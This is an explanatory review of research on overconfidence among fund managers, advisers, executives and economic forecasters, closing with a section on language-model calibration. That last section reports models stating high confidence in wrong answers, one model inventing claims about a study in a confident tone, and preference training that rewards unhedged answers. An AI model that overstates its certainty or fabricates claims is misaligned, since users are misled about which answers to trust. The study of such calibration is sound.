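An increase of one standard deviation in a letter's negativity, or about ten more negative words in a letter of average length, was associated with monthly flows lower by 0.13% of the fund's assets. For a fund of average size, that is $3.08 million. A one-standard-deviation change in the past year's return was associated with a 0.63% difference in flows, so investors responded about five times as strongly to returns as to tone.

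Letter tone probably caused at least part of this difference. Hillert and colleagues compared letters from the same fund and controlled for past returns and events such as a change of manager. In daily data, tone was not linked to flows until the last five days before the fund filed its report with the regulator, when some investors may already have received copies. The link was strongest in the five days after filing. It was stronger for younger funds, whose investors have fewer past returns to judge by.

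Investors penalised funds whose letters did not match their results. Hillert and colleagues called a letter inconsistent if it was more cheerful than most when the fund's returns had been worse than most, or gloomier than most when they had been better. Inconsistent letters were associated with monthly flows lower by 0.36% of assets. A one-standard-deviation improvement in tone was associated with flows about 0.21% higher among consistent letters, but less than 0.05% higher among inconsistent ones.

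These figures suggest that candour serves a manager slightly better after a bad half-year, as the calibration hypothesis would predict. If her letter is one standard deviation gloomier than average, she can expect flows about 0.21% lower. If it is one standard deviation more cheerful, she can expect flows about 0.31% lower, because the penalty for inconsistency outweighs the small gain from the tone. Readers can easily spot a mismatch between tone and results because the same report gives the fund's returns. The penalty isn't purely for spin, however, since it also applies to managers who wrote gloomily about good results.

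In a draft paper, *When Mutual Fund Managers Write Confidently*, Du, Jiao and colleagues (2019) measured certainty in 10,813 letters from 1,477 actively managed American stock funds, written between 2006 and 2016. They started with a psychological dictionary's list of overstatement words and used a computer to group words with similar meanings. One group of 119 words, including "absolute", "exact", "confirm" and "prove", seemed to express certainty. For comparison, they asked people which words made a fund manager sound confident. People chose many of the same words, but added others that convey intensity, such as "significant" and "huge".

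Neither list had any detectable relation to fund flows over the next six months. The second list is stronger evidence against the claim that confidence attracts money, because people themselves considered its words confident, whereas investors might miss signals that only a computer can find. Emotional exaggeration, using words like "fantastic" and "incredible", didn't attract money either, and poor performers who used it attracted less.

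Du and colleagues also found no response to tone, which conflicts with Hillert and colleagues' main result. The difference may come from how they measured flows. Hillert and colleagues found a small effect, concentrated in the first two weeks, which could easily be obscured over six months by investors' other reasons for moving money. Hillert and colleagues also studied more funds and focused on negative words. They found no effect for positive words.

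Du and colleagues could have missed a small effect of certainty for the same reason. But Hillert and colleagues tested something similar with their monthly data, using a method sensitive enough to detect investors' dislike of bad news, and found that words expressing uncertainty and hedges such as "may" were unrelated to flows.

Neither study can rule out that confidence sells funds in person, where salespeople may speak much more freely than managers write. Fund executives must certify the reports that contain these letters, and exaggeration can expose a fund to lawsuits, so managers have reason to write cautiously. In Du and colleagues' sample, fewer than one word in a hundred was on the computer's list of certainty words.

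### Optimism that attracts money in China

Chinese funds must publish their outlook for the market. In *Beliefs That Predict Returns and Beliefs That Attract Flows*, Gao, Xiong and Yuan (2026) separated the views in these outlooks into beliefs about the economy, beliefs about government policy, and sentiment, meaning optimism or pessimism that neither explained. Beliefs about policy predicted market returns. Sentiment did not, but it attracted investors' money.

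Gao and colleagues also found that funds adapt their stated beliefs to suit investors. This adaptation resembles Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, in which news outlets tell audiences what they already believe. A fund that caters to hopeful investors will sound optimistic but need not sound certain. Lai, Xin and colleagues argue in *Say and Say It in A Smart Way* that flows to Chinese funds also depend on whether managers express optimism in discussions of substance or in general remarks.

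Massa and Yadav, however, found that mutual funds whose portfolios followed market sentiment failed to attract much money. Funds that went against it performed better, by 3.8% a year after adjusting for risk, and attracted investors because of their returns. The two studies measured different things, since a manager can write a hopeful outlook while holding a contrarian portfolio.

### Managers who take the credit

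Managers may also reveal overconfidence when they explain their results, by crediting successes to themselves and blaming failures on circumstances. Psychologists call this self-attribution bias. Wang (2024), in *Heads I Win, Tails It's Chance*, trained a language model to detect it in fund reports. The model picked out sentences that explained a gain or a loss and sorted the causes into internal, such as the manager's choice of shares, and external, such as the economy. The study covered 15,434 reports from 1,969 funds between 2006 and 2018, according to Morningstar's *Does Overconfidence Explain Poor Active Performance?*.

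Managers were 40.6% more likely to give an internal cause for a gain than for a loss. To compare reports, Wang gave each one the score

(IC − EC) − (ID − ED),

where IC and EC are the shares of explanations that credit gains to internal and external causes, and ID and ED are the same for losses. Suppose that a manager gives ten explanations. She credits four gains to her own decisions and one to the market, and blames one loss on herself and four on the market. Her score is (0.4 − 0.1) − (0.1 − 0.4) = 0.6. If she had been equally ready to take credit and blame, it would be zero.

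A high score could be accurate if the manager's own decisions had produced the gains. Wang checked whether higher scores went with more distinctive investments, particularly when the results were good, and found no link. High scorers later traded more and took more risk of their own choosing. When a fund's score was one standard deviation higher, its risk-adjusted return over the next reporting period was 0.8% lower.

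Funds with more biased reports lost less money to withdrawals after poor results, but the bias made no significant difference after good ones. So a manager who blames the market for her losses can keep clients who would do better to leave. Of the evidence on fund managers, this comes closest to showing that markets reward overconfidence, although taking too much credit is not the same as being too certain of a forecast.

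Investors withdraw money from funds whose managers write cheerful letters after bad results, but a letter can excuse the manager without being cheerful. A manager who writes "We had a dreadful six months because interest rates rose" uses a negative tone that fits the results, but also attributes them to interest rates.

Wang argues that the bias is mostly sincere. If managers were using it to keep clients, they would show more of it after bad results, when it helps retain them. But they showed more after good results, when it had no effect on fund flows. Clients may therefore be helping biased managers stay in business without making managers biased, which would be market selection rather than adaptation.

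### Do confident managers earn higher returns?

Clients would have reason to follow confident managers if those managers also invested better. Du and colleagues found some evidence of this among funds whose returns over the previous six months were in the bottom quarter. Within this group, funds whose managers used more certainty words did better over the next six months. A certainty score two standard deviations higher, counting certainty words minus words expressing uncertainty, was associated with a risk-adjusted annualised return about 1 percentage point higher. Managers who know their poor results were bad luck may write more confidently than those who suspect they chose badly.

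The finding is fragile, however. Certainty predicted nothing when Du and colleagues looked at all funds together, and the words that people thought sounded confident predicted nothing even among poor performers. The computer's list also contains words that often have little to do with a manager's certainty. "Exceed", for example, was among the five most common, and a manager may use it just to say that her returns exceeded the market's. Even if the pattern is real, a client who relied on his own sense of which managers sounded confident would not have found the better ones.

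Eshraghi and Taffler (2020) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Fund Manager Overconfidence and Investment Performance*, a working paper first written in 2012. According to CIO's *Want Outperformance?* (2013), they examined American managers' reports from 2003 to 2009 for excessive optimism, excessive certainty and frequent self-reference. Managers near the middle of the overconfidence range tended to earn higher later returns than those at either end (an inverted U). An investor could have profited by betting on normally confident managers and against abnormally overconfident ones.

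Excessive certainty was the weakest of their three signs, possibly because fund managers routinely write in a resolute style. The other two are closer to tone and self-regard than to certainty, so the inverted U does not directly contradict Du and colleagues.

None of these studies compares stated probabilities with outcomes, so "overconfidence" here means language that is unusually bold for a fund manager. In a skilled manager, such language may be justified. *Confidence of Chinese mutual fund managers and fund performance* (2025) tries to separate justified confidence from overconfidence, and finds that confident managers traded less and that their funds benefited. The managers Wang identified as biased traded more and did worse. Managers' trading may therefore be a better guide than their writing to whether their confidence is justified.

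Experience doesn't necessarily correct managers' overconfidence. Eshraghi (2014), in *Fund Manager Overconfidence and Investment Narratives*, found that good past returns raised overconfidence among managers of more than 4,600 American funds, and that overconfidence was associated with lower later returns. Jin, Taffler and colleagues (2020), in *Fund Manager Conviction and Investment Performance*, measured conviction by how far a fund's holdings differed from its benchmark index, and found that it rose after both good and bad results.

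### Overconfident traders in a laboratory market

Researchers rarely know how confident a trader in a real market should be. Wang, Friedman and Bowen solved this in *Overconfidence and Market Performance* by giving traders clues of known quality. Their 112 participants, mostly students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, traded online in groups of eight. In each round, an asset was equally likely to be worth 100 or 300 points, and each trader privately saw two clues to its value. Weak clues were right 60% of the time and strong clues 80%.

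If both of a trader's weak clues are favourable, the asset has a 69% chance of being worth 300 points, so she should value it at about 238. If she values it at 260, she is overconfident by 22 points, a case of overprecision.

Overconfidence was most costly when half the traders had strong clues, half had weak ones, and nobody knew how good anyone else's clues were. Wang, Friedman and Bowen consider this the most realistic setting. Among experienced traders, each extra point of overconfidence was associated with about 4.3 points less profit per round. A trader overconfident by 22 points would lose about 95 points of profit per round, or 18% of what she would otherwise have earned.

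Overconfidence did much less harm to experienced traders in two other settings than in the first, but it is doubtful that it helped them. In one setting everyone had weak clues, and in the other everyone knew that half the clues were strong. The paper reports that overconfidence raised profits in both, but the coefficients behind this claim measure differences from the first setting, where overconfidence reduced profits. Adding them to the loss in the first setting gives a loss of about 1.4 points of profit per point of overconfidence when all clues were weak, and a gain of about 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero, when traders knew about the mixture. There were also only two sessions of experienced traders for each kind of market.

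Trading did not systematically change traders' overconfidence. But the researchers could test this only by asking traders, before and after each three-minute round, how they expected their profits to rank against the others'. That measures overplacement, which was almost uncorrelated with overprecision among these traders, so the experiment can't show whether trading makes people less certain of their forecasts.

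Traders also could not go broke, because they received new assets every round and could borrow freely. The market therefore never removed those who lost money, unlike in the models of trader survival.

### Advice across a desk

People who hire a personal financial adviser usually have even less information to judge by, since advisers don't publish returns as funds do. In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors posing as clients to financial advisers. Some auditors presented portfolios that chased recent winners, which suits advisers' financial interests. Others presented portfolios that ran against those interests, such as index funds with very low fees.

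Advisers often failed to correct their clients' mistakes, and reinforced those that made the advisers money. They encouraged clients to chase returns and pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the client already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio. Because an index fund offers roughly the market's return, an active fund's higher fee makes sense only if its manager is likely to beat the market. An adviser who recommends the active fund therefore implies more confidence in its manager than the evidence available to the client usually justifies.

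The audit does not show whether a cautious adviser would have lost these clients, or how certain the advisers sounded. In a statement to Congress about the research, Schoar explained one of the concerns behind it, which was that poorly informed customers make it hard for honest advisers to compete, because rivals might "lure consumers with exaggerated claims". The study did not establish that this happens.

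Price and Stone's students, who preferred the overconfident adviser, were in a similar position to these advisers' clients, except that the students saw how each stock turned out. So the claim may well hold better for personal advisers than for fund managers, but there is less field evidence on advisers. Researchers could test it by sending real savers to several advisers, recording how sure each adviser sounds, and seeing whom the savers hire.

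### Returns as a reward for boldness

There is little evidence that fund managers attract more money by sounding certain. Neither study of certainty in fund letters found that it affected where investors put their money, although investors do respond to good news, to excuses after bad results and, above all, to past returns. Overconfident managers could still attract money because their returns are more extreme, even if clients don't notice their confidence.

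Suppose that cautious and bold managers both match the market on average, but luck typically moves a cautious manager's yearly result by 5 percentage points and a bold one's by 10. A cautious manager has about a 2% chance of beating the market by more than 10 points in a year, and a bold one has about a 16% chance. If there are equal numbers of each, about seven in eight of the managers who do this will be bold. A client who picks last year's winners will therefore mostly pick bold managers, even if the client has read nothing they wrote.

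There is some evidence that overconfident managers take more risk. Wang's self-crediting managers did, and *Fund manager narcissism* (Bauer, Scheld and Stolper, 2020), which used 744 interviews with fund managers, found that narcissists also took more investment risk, without earning higher returns. Narcissists ran larger funds, with about 10% more assets for each standard deviation of narcissism, but investors did not respond to narcissism itself, whether the fund did well or badly. Narcissists may instead have sought out bigger funds, or fund companies may have preferred to hire them for those funds.

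Boldness also produces more very poor results. In the example, bold managers are just as likely to trail the market by 10 points as to beat it by 10, so boldness benefits them only if clients add more money to winning funds than they withdraw from losing ones. Hillert and colleagues found that flows of investors' money responded most strongly to differences in performance among the top fifth of funds, although this pattern was weaker than in studies of earlier decades. Funds with five stars from the rating company Morningstar also attracted a disproportionate amount of money.

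Success may make fund managers more overconfident. Eshraghi found that their overconfidence rises after good returns. Good returns also attract new clients, so many of those clients may arrive just as the manager has become too confident.

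## Employers, executives and professional forecasters

An employer choosing a new manager usually knows more about the candidates than an investor knows about a fund manager or a viewer knows about a pundit. She may have worked with some of them for years. But results at work often depend on luck and on other people's efforts, and she will never find out how the candidates she rejected would have done.

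### Confidence as a qualification

Anderson, Brion, Moore and Kennedy (2012) found in *A Status-Enhancement Account of Overconfidence* that people who overrated themselves gained status in groups because others thought they were competent. This is evidence about overplacement, not excessive certainty.

Voters also choose people for jobs, and they seem to prefer optimists. Zullow and Seligman analyzed speeches by American presidential candidates and found that the more optimistic candidate won nine out of ten elections, according to Moore and Bazerman. But a president running for re-election in a strong economy has good reason to be optimistic, and would probably win anyway.

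Employers may want confident staff because they think confidence improves performance. In a survey by Armor, Massey and Sackett, the overwhelming majority endorsed optimism, even excessive optimism, because they thought it would help bring about the outcome they hoped for. The maths experiment by Tenney, Logg and Moore counts against this view, and in follow-up experiments they also found no benefit from raised confidence in trivia quizzes, attention, athletic performance or physical endurance.

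Moore and Bazerman accept that confidence may help when it makes someone persist at a task. They also note that confident people tend to perform better, probably because competence produces both confidence and success, but the correlation is not strong. An employer who knows nothing else about two applicants can therefore reasonably favour the more confident one, but she shouldn't expect her staff to work better if she coaches them to feel more confident.

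Employers can also profit from workers' mistaken beliefs. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (Santos-Pinto and de la Rosa, 2020) describes research by Hoffman and Burks on truck drivers, who persistently overestimated their weekly mileage. Drivers who overestimated were less likely to quit, so their employers earned a better return on training them. A driver who is paid by the mile and expects too many miles also expects too much pay, and so has less reason to look for another job.

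An employer who suspects that an applicant is exaggerating can ask him to bet on his claims. Moore and Bazerman call this a contingent contract. Britain's Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public policy, won over sceptics by promising to disband after two years if it had not returned ten times its cost.

Suppose a salesman says he is 90% sure of meeting a target. His employer offers to cut his salary by £10,000 and pay him an extra £15,000 if he meets it. If he is right, his expected gain is £3,500. If he privately thinks his chance is 50%, he expects to lose £2,500 and will refuse. But a salesman who sincerely believes in a 90% chance will accept and get the job, even if the true figure is 50%. The contract therefore exposes bluffers but not the sincerely overconfident. The employer's only protection against the overconfident is that they will bear some of the cost of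 their mistake.

### Promotion by results

Overconfident people can also rise in a company that ignores how confident they seem. Goel and Thakor (2008) modelled this as a contest among managers to replace a retiring chief executive. Li explains in *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection* that some managers in the model are overconfident, some rational and some diffident. The overconfident ones underestimate risk, so they take more of it without meaning to, and one of them often ends up with the best result.

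An example shows how strong the effect can be. Ten managers each choose between two projects. The safe one earns £1 million for certain. The risky one has a 30% chance of earning £3 million and otherwise earns nothing, so it is worth £0.9 million on average. Eight managers judge this correctly and choose the safe project. The other two think the risky project has a 60% chance of success, which would make it worth £1.8 million on average, so they choose it.

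If the company promotes whoever earns the most, an overconfident manager wins whenever at least one of the two risky projects succeeds. The chance of that is 1 − 0.7² = 51%, even though only 20% of the candidates are overconfident and their projects earn less on average. If the winners of many such contests then compete for more senior jobs, about half of the candidates will be overconfident. With five overconfident candidates out of ten, the chance that one of them wins rises to 83%.

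Realistic managers might also take the risky project if they wanted the promotion badly enough, like the forecasters who exaggerate to win a contest. Overconfidence would then be less of an advantage. The advantage would also shrink if the company compared managers' predictions with their results over many projects, because an overconfident manager would succeed about half as often as she predicted. But a large project can take years, and a manager may finish only two or three before she is up for promotion.

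Li found disproportionately many overconfident chief executives working in and retiring from innovative industries. This fits the model if risky projects are more common there. The pattern could also arise if overconfident people were drawn to those industries or if boards wanted bold leaders for them.

Studies of chief executives often infer overconfidence from their investments. Malmendier and Tate, whose work Santos-Pinto and de la Rosa summarise, looked for chief executives who persistently failed to reduce their personal exposure to their company's risk, for example by holding stock options for too long. These executives were 65% more likely to complete mergers and tended to overpay for the companies they bought. But an executive might keep her options because she knows something good about the company that investors don't, or because selling would look bad. Even if she is overconfident,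 we can't tell from her options whether she already was when the board chose her. Success may have made her overconfident later, as it seems to do with fund managers.

### How often certain professionals are right

Surveys of professionals' probability estimates give more direct evidence. Every quarter, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks economic forecasters to divide 100% among several ranges for figures such as growth and inflation. A forecaster might give growth between 2% and 3% a 60% chance and spread the other 40% over higher and lower ranges.

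Campbell and Moore (2024), in *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, analysed 16,559 of the survey's forecasts, going back to 1968. On average, forecasters were 53% confident in the range they thought most likely, but that range was correct 23% of the time. According to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), those who were 100% confident were right only about two thirds of the time. Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024) reports little evidence of optimism. The forecasters were too sure of their forecasts whether they predicted good or bad outcomes.

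Finance chiefs did at least as badly with the stock market. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) asked finance chiefs at large American companies for a range that had an 80% chance of containing the coming year's return on the S&P 500. Santos-Pinto and de la Rosa report that these ranges contained the actual return only about a third of the time. Predicting the S&P 500 isn't a finance chief's job, but those who gave narrower ranges were also surer about their own companies' projects, and their companies invested more.

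Early forecasts of the COVID-19 pandemic showed a similar gap. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* reports that experts gave four ranges, each meant to have a 75% chance of containing the outcome.

| Experts | What they predicted | Confidence | How often they were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic forecasters, on average | Growth, inflation and similar figures | 53% | 23% |
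| Economic forecasters when certain | The same | 100% | About 67% |
| Finance chiefs | The S&P 500's return over a year | 80% | About 33% |
| COVID-19 experts | Measures of the pandemic's size | 75% | Less than 50% |

These samples are less informative than their size suggests, because many of the forecasts are about the same events. When the stock market crashes, nearly every finance chief is wrong at once. The COVID-19 study covers only four quantities in one pandemic, which turned out worse than most of the experts expected.

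A second analysis of the economic survey reached a more favourable result. In *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), Marco Del Negro of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York looked at the whole spread of each forecaster's probabilities, not just the most likely range. He divided each squared forecast error by the variance implied by the forecaster's probabilities. This ratio should average one if forecasters are neither overconfident nor underconfident.

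For forecasts one to two years ahead, the ratio was between two and four, so forecasters were overconfident. A ratio of four means errors were typically twice as large as forecasters had allowed for. If errors follow a bell curve, an 80% range from such a forecaster will contain the outcome about 48% of the time. By the same calculation, the finance chiefs' errors were about three times as large as their ranges implied.

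For forecasts less than a year ahead, the ratio was below one, meaning the forecasters were slightly more accurate than they thought. The estimates for longer forecasts are also imprecise. Overconfidence about growth was statistically clear only for forecasts more than six quarters ahead. For inflation, Del Negro could not rule out that forecasters were well calibrated.

The two analyses differ partly because they measure different things. A forecaster can be too sure of the range she thinks most likely and still give too much probability to very high or very low growth. She would be overconfident by Campbell and Moore's measure, but might not be by Del Negro's. Campbell and Moore's figures are more useful to a client who wants to know how far to trust a forecaster's best guess, while whether the whole spread is wide enough matters more to a bank preparing for a bad year.

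### Whether selection made them overconfident

Overconfidence among economists about their forecasts wouldn't show that employers or clients selected them for it, because most people are too sure of their judgments, including people who aren't paid to forecast. In the COVID-19 study, the experts were overconfident, but laypeople were more so and were also less accurate, even those who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test.

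This comparison is some evidence against the claim that markets favour overconfidence, but doesn't refute the claim. Epidemiologists aren't a random sample of the public. Their training may have made them much better calibrated, and employers may then have favoured the more overconfident among them.

Selecting for overconfidence also works only if people are consistently overconfident across tasks. If someone is overconfident about one task and cautious about the next, an employer who hires them for a bold interview answer won't necessarily get a bold forecaster. Sophia Li (2024), a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, compared people's overconfidence across baseball forecasts, abstract puzzles and guesses about weight. Neither overestimation nor overplacement was stable across tasks, though overprecision might be, depending on how researchers ask about it.

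Some professional forecasters seem to be consistently more certain than others. Del Negro found that those who expressed little uncertainty in one survey tended to do so in later ones, and that the differences between forecasters were large. For next year's growth, the most confident forecasters' probabilities usually had a standard deviation below one percentage point, while the least confident forecasters' often had one above two. If the probabilities follow a normal distribution, the most confident forecasters' 80% ranges would usually be less than 2.6 points wide, and the least confident forecasters' would often be more than 5.1 points wide. Employers could therefore select for certainty. But some of the more certain forecasters may have better information, which would be a sensible reason to select them.

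Campbell and Moore found that experienced forecasters were right more often but were also more confident, so they were no better calibrated. Cautious forecasters may have left the field, but experience alone can also produce this pattern. Santos-Pinto and de la Rosa cite Sanchez and Dunning's finding that people learning a new task start with little overprecision, become much too sure after a little feedback, and then level off. For example, a young economist who correctly predicts her first two recessions may become more confident than two results can justify.

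Researchers can use the survey to separate the two explanations because they can follow the same forecaster from one quarter to the next. If forecasters who drop out were better calibrated than those who stay, selection would be a plausible cause. If individual forecasters become more overconfident over time, learning or adaptation would be more likely. Forecasters can stop answering the survey without losing their jobs, so the test would work better if researchers also knew where the dropouts went next.

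Some evidence bears on whether forecasters believe their own exaggerations. Broer and Kohlhas found in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* that professional forecasters revise their forecasts too much. For example, an economist who expects growth of 2% might get new information that justifies 2.4%, but raise her forecast to 3%. An observer could then predict from the size of her revision that growth would probably fall short of her forecast.

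A forecaster who revises too much may have too much faith in her new information, or may want to stand out from her rivals. But Broer and Kohlhas also found that forecasters overreact to some public news and underreact to other public news. Existing theories of either kind struggle to explain this, but they showed that a model of sincerely overconfident forecasters can produce both patterns. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, separated revisions due to public information from the rest, and also concluded that forecasters trust their private information too much.

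These studies point towards sincere error. The Philadelphia survey also publishes individual forecasts without names, so forecasters can't win clients with their answers. But they may send the survey the same numbers they give clients, and any exaggeration meant for clients would then show up in the survey too.

### Forecasters who get quick feedback

Some forecasters are well calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift, Minster et al., 2017) studied thousands of people who forecast world events over three years. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by only 3%. Training and working in teams reduced this to 1%.

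The contrast with the economic survey is large, but it has several possible causes. The tournament's organisers scored probability forecasts against outcomes, and designed the questions and training to improve people's judgment. The participants also had no clients to impress. The result shows that people can be well calibrated about difficult political questions, but it does not separate the effect of feedback from the effect of having no sales motive.

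Del Negro's results also seem to suggest that quick feedback helps, since economists were overconfident about the distant future but not about the next few quarters. But near-term forecasts are also easier because a forecaster already knows a lot about a year's growth by its last quarter. And quick feedback is clearly not enough for everyone, since truck drivers find out every week how far they drove and still overestimate how far they will drive.

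Weather forecasters learn within a day or so whether they were right, so an employer could soon catch one who exaggerated, but employers and viewers might not mind. Suppose a commercial television station knows that the chance of rain is 10%. Viewers who get soaked at a picnic will blame the station, but viewers who carry an umbrella for nothing probably won't, so the station might say 20%. Over 100 such days it would rain on about ten, so the exaggeration would be easy to detect, but viewers might prefer it to an honest forecast. A public weather service that doesn't depend on ratings has less reason to exaggerate.

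In this example, customers push the station away from certainty, because a 20% chance of rain is a less certain forecast of a dry day than a 10% chance. The direction of the push depends on which mistakes customers resent. A similar motive could explain a result in Santos-Pinto and de la Rosa's review. In a 1981 study, physicians were 88% confident in their pneumonia diagnoses but right only 20% of the time. They may have been badly overconfident, but some may have stated a high probability out of caution, because missing a case of pneumonia is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray.

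### Bold predictions that come true

An employer or client who wants an accurate forecaster may look for someone who predicted the last crisis. This can be a bad way to choose. Suppose recessions happen in one year out of ten and are very hard to predict. Of 100 forecasters, 80 are careful. They predict a recession in 10% of the years that have one and 1% of the years that don't. The other 20 are reckless and predict a recession in half of all years, chosen at random.

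| | Careful forecasters | Reckless forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasters | 80 | 20 |
| Years in which they are right | 90% | 50% |
| Number who predict a given recession | 8 | 10 |
| Chance that a recession they predict will happen | 53% | 10% |

After a recession, 18 forecasters can say they predicted it, and 10 of them are reckless. A client who hires one of the 18 has a 56% chance of getting a reckless forecaster, compared with 20% if he had chosen a forecaster at random.

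In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, by contrast, a correct recession call is good evidence of ability, because better economists have stronger grounds for an extreme view. Which account fits a given profession depends on whether its better or weaker forecasters make the extreme forecasts. Deaves, Lei and Schröder studied a panel of German stock market forecasters in *Forecaster overconfidence and market survey performance* and found that extreme forecasts tended to come from the weak ones. A client who chose a forecaster from that panel because of one spectacular success might well do worse than if he had ignored that success.

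Some forecasters also have more to gain than others from a spectacular success. Mitchell and Pearce examined forecasts of interest rates and exchange rates by the Wall Street Journal's panel of economists. Most of the economists could not beat a random walk model, which in its simplest form predicts that tomorrow's rate will be the same as today's. Independent forecasters seemed to make more radical predictions than those who worked for financial institutions. Independent forecasters rely on their reputations to attract clients, and one famous success may bring in more clients than several forgotten failures drive away, while a bank economist's employer may remember the failures. But people who like making radical predictions may also prefer to work for themselves, so incentives may not be the cause of the difference.

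Clients can protect themselves by asking for all of a forecaster's recession calls, including the failed ones. In the example, a careful forecaster makes about one false prediction of recession for every correct one, and a reckless forecaster makes nine. The reckless forecaster's record would reveal this pattern within a few years, if someone had kept it.

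## Are AI systems overconfident, and do users reward it?

Researchers can compile an AI system's track record in days by having it answer thousands of questions and give a probability for each. Most of this research covers large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and has found many of them overconfident. It is much less clear whether users prefer the overconfident ones, because few studies have let users choose.

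### Stated confidence and actual accuracy

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models six sets of questions, including true-or-false trivia, science questions, reading comprehension and logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. The models also stated how likely each answer was to be right. On average, they were 88% confident and 79% accurate.

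The size of that gap depends on the questions. The models did well on science and reading, where all but one were underconfident. On the logic puzzles they were right only 58.6% of the time and were overconfident. An easier set of tests could therefore have made the same models look underconfident. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect, and Moore and Healy's quiz-takers showed something similar.

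Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval, which varies the difficulty of a question without changing its subject. A model is told a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the real probability, so luck doesn't affect the comparison. The models were overconfident about guesses within one year, with an average confidence of 34.2% when the real probability was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, they were underconfident, averaging 80.5% when the real probability was 92.0%. The real probability rose by 82 points between the hardest and easiest versions, but the models' confidence rose by only 46.

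Five of the 11 were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On LifeEval, their confidence averaged 53.5% and their accuracy 54.2%, while the other six averaged 66.5% and 52.8%. The two groups were about equally accurate, so nearly all of the other models' extra confidence was overconfidence. The reasoning models' confidence also correlated much more strongly with the real probabilities, at 0.94 compared with 0.48 for the others. Some of the models' training data may have included the life tables, though, so they might do worse on less familiar questions.

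Models can also misjudge their own overall performance. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a test in which Google's Gemini predicted it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches. It got fewer than one right on average, and afterwards estimated it had got more than 14. By contrast, people in Moore and Healy's experiment moved their estimates towards their real scores after taking a quiz.

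### Newer models

The models that Michael and colleagues tested, such as GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, predate the current generation. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) audited six newer models, each from a different laboratory, in September 2026. The models answered each of 41 questions three times by searching a folder of invented financial documents. To answer one question, a model had to find which version of a fund's rules was in force on a given date and whether that version allowed a certain kind of bond.

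In the harder version of the test, irrelevant documents surrounded the useful ones. The models gave 167 wrong answers with a numerical confidence, and 120 of these (72%) had a confidence of 80 or more out of 100. The table gives figures for each model, calculated from Sánchez's results and excluding answers without a numerical confidence.

| Model | Correct answers | Confidence minus accuracy | Wrong answers with confidence of 80 or more |
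|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 79% | +19 points | 24 of 26 |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 81% | +8 points | 18 of 23 |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 81% | +8 points | 16 of 23 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 74% | +11 points | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 73% | +21 points | 22 of 31 |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 74% | +21 points | 25 of 32 |

GPT-5.6 gave a confidence rating of 90 or more for 118 of its 123 answers, so the ratings barely helped users decide which answers to check. Alibaba's model gave ratings that high for only 76 answers, and 93% of those were right. It was overconfident mostly in its lower-confidence answers, such as those rated in the 80s, of which 58% were right.

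The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong over their wording, such as "$8.4M" where the answer key had "$8.4 million". Such mistakes make models look more overconfident, since they are usually confident when they are right. Under provisional re-scoring, the share of wrong answers with a confidence of 80 or more fell from 72% to about 50%. But grading doesn't affect a model's stated confidence, so GPT-5.6's near-constant 98 is more certain than the size of any gap.

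A user who kept count of such a model's mistakes could detect its overconfidence quickly. Suppose its stated accuracy is 98% but its true accuracy is 79%. By the same arithmetic as for a human adviser, a user who started out undecided should expect to need about nine checked answers to reach odds of 20 to 1 against the stated figure. If the stated accuracy were only 88%, the user would need about 93.

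In ordinary use, though, a chatbot usually gives no number to check. While preparing the audit, Sánchez asked Fable 5 for help. It produced accurate tables of results and three invented claims about the study itself, all in the same confident tone. This is one incident, but it shows how correct figures can make the false statements beside them more believable.

### How training can favour a confident tone

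Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers people like. The second stage seems to cause much of the miscalibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six openly available models before and after that stage. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, in either direction, rose from about 6 percentage points to 19. Formatting the questions as a chat raised it to 22. The models also became slightly more accurate.

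Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then asked the models how confident they were in particular answers. Depending on how the researchers measured confidence, it was 16 to 27 points higher when the chat presented an answer as the model's own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. A user who wants a more realistic figure could therefore paste the answer into a new message and ask how likely it is to be right.

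This second stage resembles adaptation in human experts, because it changes how an existing system speaks based on what is rewarded. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a "reward model" to predict which one people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer answers that sound certain, the chatbot will learn to sound certain, even if nobody intended it.

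There is some evidence that users reward overconfidence. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review, describes research in which reward models scored hedged statements lower than plain ones, which suggests that the people whose choices trained them disliked uncertainty. Statements with added emphasis also scored lower than plain ones, so a chatbot would gain more by dropping "I think" than by adding "I'm certain". *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every reward model it tested scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they expressed uncertainty. Training on such scores would discourage a chatbot from hedging when its answer is wrong, which is when users most need it to hedge.

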